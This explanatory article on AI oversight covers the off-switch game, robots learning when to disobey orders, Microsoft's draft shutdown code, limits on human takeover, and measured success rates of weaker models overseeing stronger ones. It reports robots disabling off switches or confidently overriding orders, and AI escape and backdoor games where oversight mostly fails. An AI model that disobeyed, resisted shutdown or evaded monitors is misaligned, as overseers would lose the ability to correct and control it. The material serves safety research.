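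Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′(U) is how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow an action as its value rises, and P(correction) is the probability that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of the human's judgement, which falls to zero as the robot becomes certain of U. The second is what the robot would lose if something unrelated to U, such as lightning, triggered the switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

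Sometimes the robot is right not to wait for the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a very poor judge.

Designers can't solve the problem just by making the robot more uncertain. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it more reason to wait but made it less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from. The game also assumes that the robot learns what the human wants only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

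### The cost of obeying, and of a wrong model

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and chooses whether to follow it. The human knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. A robot that always obeys can't do better than those orders, just as an agent that copies its supervisor perfectly can't do better than the supervisor.

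Milli and colleagues measure how much more reward a robot earns, on average, than it would by following every order. The difference can be positive only if the robot sometimes disobeys. They prove that a robot that has a correct model of the human and infers what the human wants from past orders never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does better unless the human always gives the best order. As the robot learns, it comes to follow orders only when they are the best choice. It eventually gains most from disobeying people who give poor orders, but it learns more slowly from them because their orders are less reliable evidence of what they want.

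These results change if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. Suppose a car is built to assume that its passenger cares only about speed, and it can take a slow, medium or fast road. The passenger orders the medium road because it goes past a pharmacy. A passenger who liked speed would choose the fast road and one who disliked it would choose the slow road, so the car can't explain the order by any preference in its model. It would treat the order as a mistake and disobey with great confidence. In the off-switch game, a confident robot has little reason to wait for the human's decision.

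In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than the always-obedient robot. It is therefore safer to give a robot's model too many features than too few.

Milli and colleagues also found a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally and checks, for each one, whether it would have followed that order if it had seen no others. With the method they used to infer preferences, the answer should nearly always be yes. If it often isn't, the robot keeps obeying. This did better than the ordinary method when features were missing, and equally well when they weren't. They conclude that robots should eventually decide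 for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

### Authority that doesn't depend on skill

Both analyses make obedience depend on who is more likely to be right. Another view is that the right to stop a system belongs to the people who are responsible for it or have to live with the results. A surgeon knows far more about an operation than the patient, but still needs the patient's consent.

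*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) applies this view to programming. An agent might predict the consequences of a decision better than any engineer, but the decision trades off costs, risks and obligations that the project's owners are responsible for. The paper argues that the scope of human authority should stay the same as agents improve, but exercising it should take less effort.

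Another argument for a fixed rule is practical. An agent that decides whether to accept a shutdown relies on its model of what humans want, which may be wrong. In the example with values of +10 and −10, a robot that is 99 per cent confident its action is good expects to lose 0.9 by waiting for a human who errs 10 per cent of the time. But if such actions are good only 80 per cent of the time, waiting gains 1. A rule of always waiting is better than acting without waiting whenever the robot's true accuracy is below 90 per cent, however confident it is.

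Microsoft AI took this approach with its own models in its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the models must not resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people, and that any AI systems they delegate work to must also obey shutdown instructions. *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the models must treat any violation of the code as a failure, so breaking a rule to finish a task wouldn't count as success.

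The requirement to accept shutdown in Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct doesn't depend on people being more skilled than the AI. MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026) reports that Microsoft expects AI to surpass human performance at most tasks within a decade. The company had already said in November 2025 that it would put human control ahead of maximum capability, according to *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025). It plans to use a revised code to guide development from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well models trained on it will comply.

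The word "authorised" rules out the toddler in the car without letting the car judge every order on its merits. But authorised people can be mistaken or malicious, and a model that never resists shutdown will also accept a shutdown that does harm.

Some people object to the aim itself. A post on the forum LessWrong, *towards humanist superintelligence*, compares Microsoft's goal of "subordinate, controllable AI" to slavery. This objection matters if AI systems have interests of their own. The off-switch game excludes that possibility by assuming that the robot wants only what is best for the human.

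An operator can keep the authority to stop an agent without routinely controlling how it works. For example, they could stop correcting how a robot inserts a connector but keep the right to halt it.

### What a takeover needs

A right to take over is useful only if the supervisor can exercise it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines oversight as a combination of understanding and control, and warns that an organisation may fail to use the oversight capacity it has, because of cost or negligence. During a live takeover, the supervisor has to notice the problem, understand it in time and have a safe state to return the system to.

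The supervisor's understanding is likely to fail first when the agent's reasons are beyond them. Someone watching a superhuman Go program can see every move, but can't tell a brilliant move from a blunder if both look strange, so unfamiliar behaviour is no longer a useful warning. A supervisor will cause many false alarms by stopping everything unfamiliar, but will miss real errors by trusting the agent.

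The next problem is time, because a supervisor needs longer to understand a complicated action than the agent needs to carry it out. This problem is worst for tasks that are easy to do but hard to verify. If an agent makes 1,000 changes to a program in a day and a person needs five minutes to check each one, checking them all takes about 83 hours. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the speed and number of AI agents' actions already exceed what the person legally responsible for them can supervise.

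Whether there is a safe state to stop in depends largely on the task. A robot arm can usually freeze and a car can pull over, but an agent can't take back an email it has sent, and a walking robot may fall if it loses power mid-step. Greater skill can take an agent into situations that its supervisor couldn't handle. If a car is cornering faster than its supervisor could drive, giving the supervisor the wheel may cause a crash. It is safer for the supervisor to tell the car to stop and let it slow itself down, but this works only if the car obeys.

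Supervisors also get less practice as agents improve. Suppose each episode lasts five minutes and the supervisor works eight hours a day. If the agent needs a takeover in one episode out of 100, the supervisor takes over about once a day. At one in 1,000, that falls to about once every ten working days, and these may be the hardest cases. People who operate robots remotely are likely to lose some of their skill at the controls, and supervisors who no longer do the task may also get worse at recognising problems.

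The EU's AI Act requires oversight by people who can interpret a system's behaviour, intervene and override it, according to *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in companies. The proposal recommends measuring the results of override drills, because a failure of oversight can otherwise go unnoticed. For example, a company could insert a known fault during routine work and record whether the supervisor catches it and how quickly they react. Such drills would give supervisors practice and provide an estimate of the share of errors they catch, although only for the kinds of fault that someone thought to insert.

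### Helping the supervisor judge

An AI monitor can check every action and alert the supervisor to suspicious ones. If the monitor and the supervisor each catch 60 per cent of errors, and their misses are independent, together they catch 84 per cent. If they miss the same errors, together they still catch only 60 per cent. If each wrongly flags 2 per cent of correct actions, again independently, the combined false alarm rate is almost 4 per cent. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that AI monitors face the same risks as the agents they watch, and that finding a problem doesn't prevent it.

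Another method is iterated amplification, which Christiano and two colleagues proposed in 2018. A person divides a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI system answer them, and the person combines the answers. A new system then learns to give the combined answer directly, and copies of it help the person with harder questions. Each round starts with a better helper, as in repeated policy improvement. But some questions don't divide into parts that a person can check, and a mistake in one round can carry over into the next.

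In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Suppose the supervisor in the two-junction problem has to judge an agent's choice to turn left at A. One debater points out that the long road makes the left turn worth only 4. The other replies that the short road makes it worth 10. The supervisor only has to find out what the short road is worth, which is much easier than discovering the whole route. If they can't check that, they may believe the more persuasive debater.

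Weak-to-strong generalization doesn't try to improve the judge, and relies instead on what the stronger model already knows.

People can also review an agent's results instead of watching it work. This gives them more time, and they don't need to understand how the agent got those results. But review comes too late to prevent irreversible harm, and it may miss harm that isn't visible in the results.

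*Superintelligent Software Engineering* suggests that people approve the decisions and contracts that the software must satisfy, and that automated checks test every change against them. A contract states what a part of the program must do. Contracts are shorter than the code and change less often, and there are far fewer of them than there are code changes, so people can still judge them when they can't follow the code. As with a task reward, the agent could still do harm in ways that the contracts don't cover.

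### How oversight changes with the gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker AI models can oversee stronger ones. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent. They rated each model's skill in both roles with Elo scores, the system used in chess:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

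An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent in a game would win about 9 per cent of the time. The researchers then compared these game ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. They used the fitted trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the opponent were 400 points ahead of the overseer in general ability.

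| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group through discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, whereas guessing almost never works in the other games.

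Success depended on more than the size of the capability gap between overseer and opponent. In Debate and Wargames, more capable overseers did better, but more capable opponents gained little. In Backdoor Code, more capable opponents did better, mainly because they were better at writing backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of less capable models. This suggests that some forms of oversight could remain more effective than others as both sides improve.

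Engels and colleagues also studied whether a chain of overseers could bridge a large gap in capability. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Adding steps makes each one easier, but every step has to succeed, so it also creates more chances to fail. The success rates in the table already assume the best number of steps.

Suppose each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles, and the target is 400 points ahead of the first overseer.

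| Overseer's advantage over an opponent of equal general ability | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 56% |
| None | 9% | 6% | 3% |

A chain helps in the first row because overseeing is easier than evading oversight when both sides are equally capable. Without that advantage, adding steps to the chain makes failure more likely.

These estimates are a rough guide to overseeing more capable agents. The overseers were language models, not people, and the researchers told the opponents to misbehave. A model with an unwanted goal of its own may act differently. The backdoors were also often obvious to humans. The chains were calculated from single-step games, assuming that each step is independent. In practice, an overseer that missed a problem in one model might pass on a hidden flaw to every model after it.

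Even oversight with a high success rate may not be enough if people have to repeat it and one failure means losing control for good. If each round fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of still having control after k rounds is (1 − p)ᵏ. With a 10 per cent failure rate, that chance falls below half after seven rounds.
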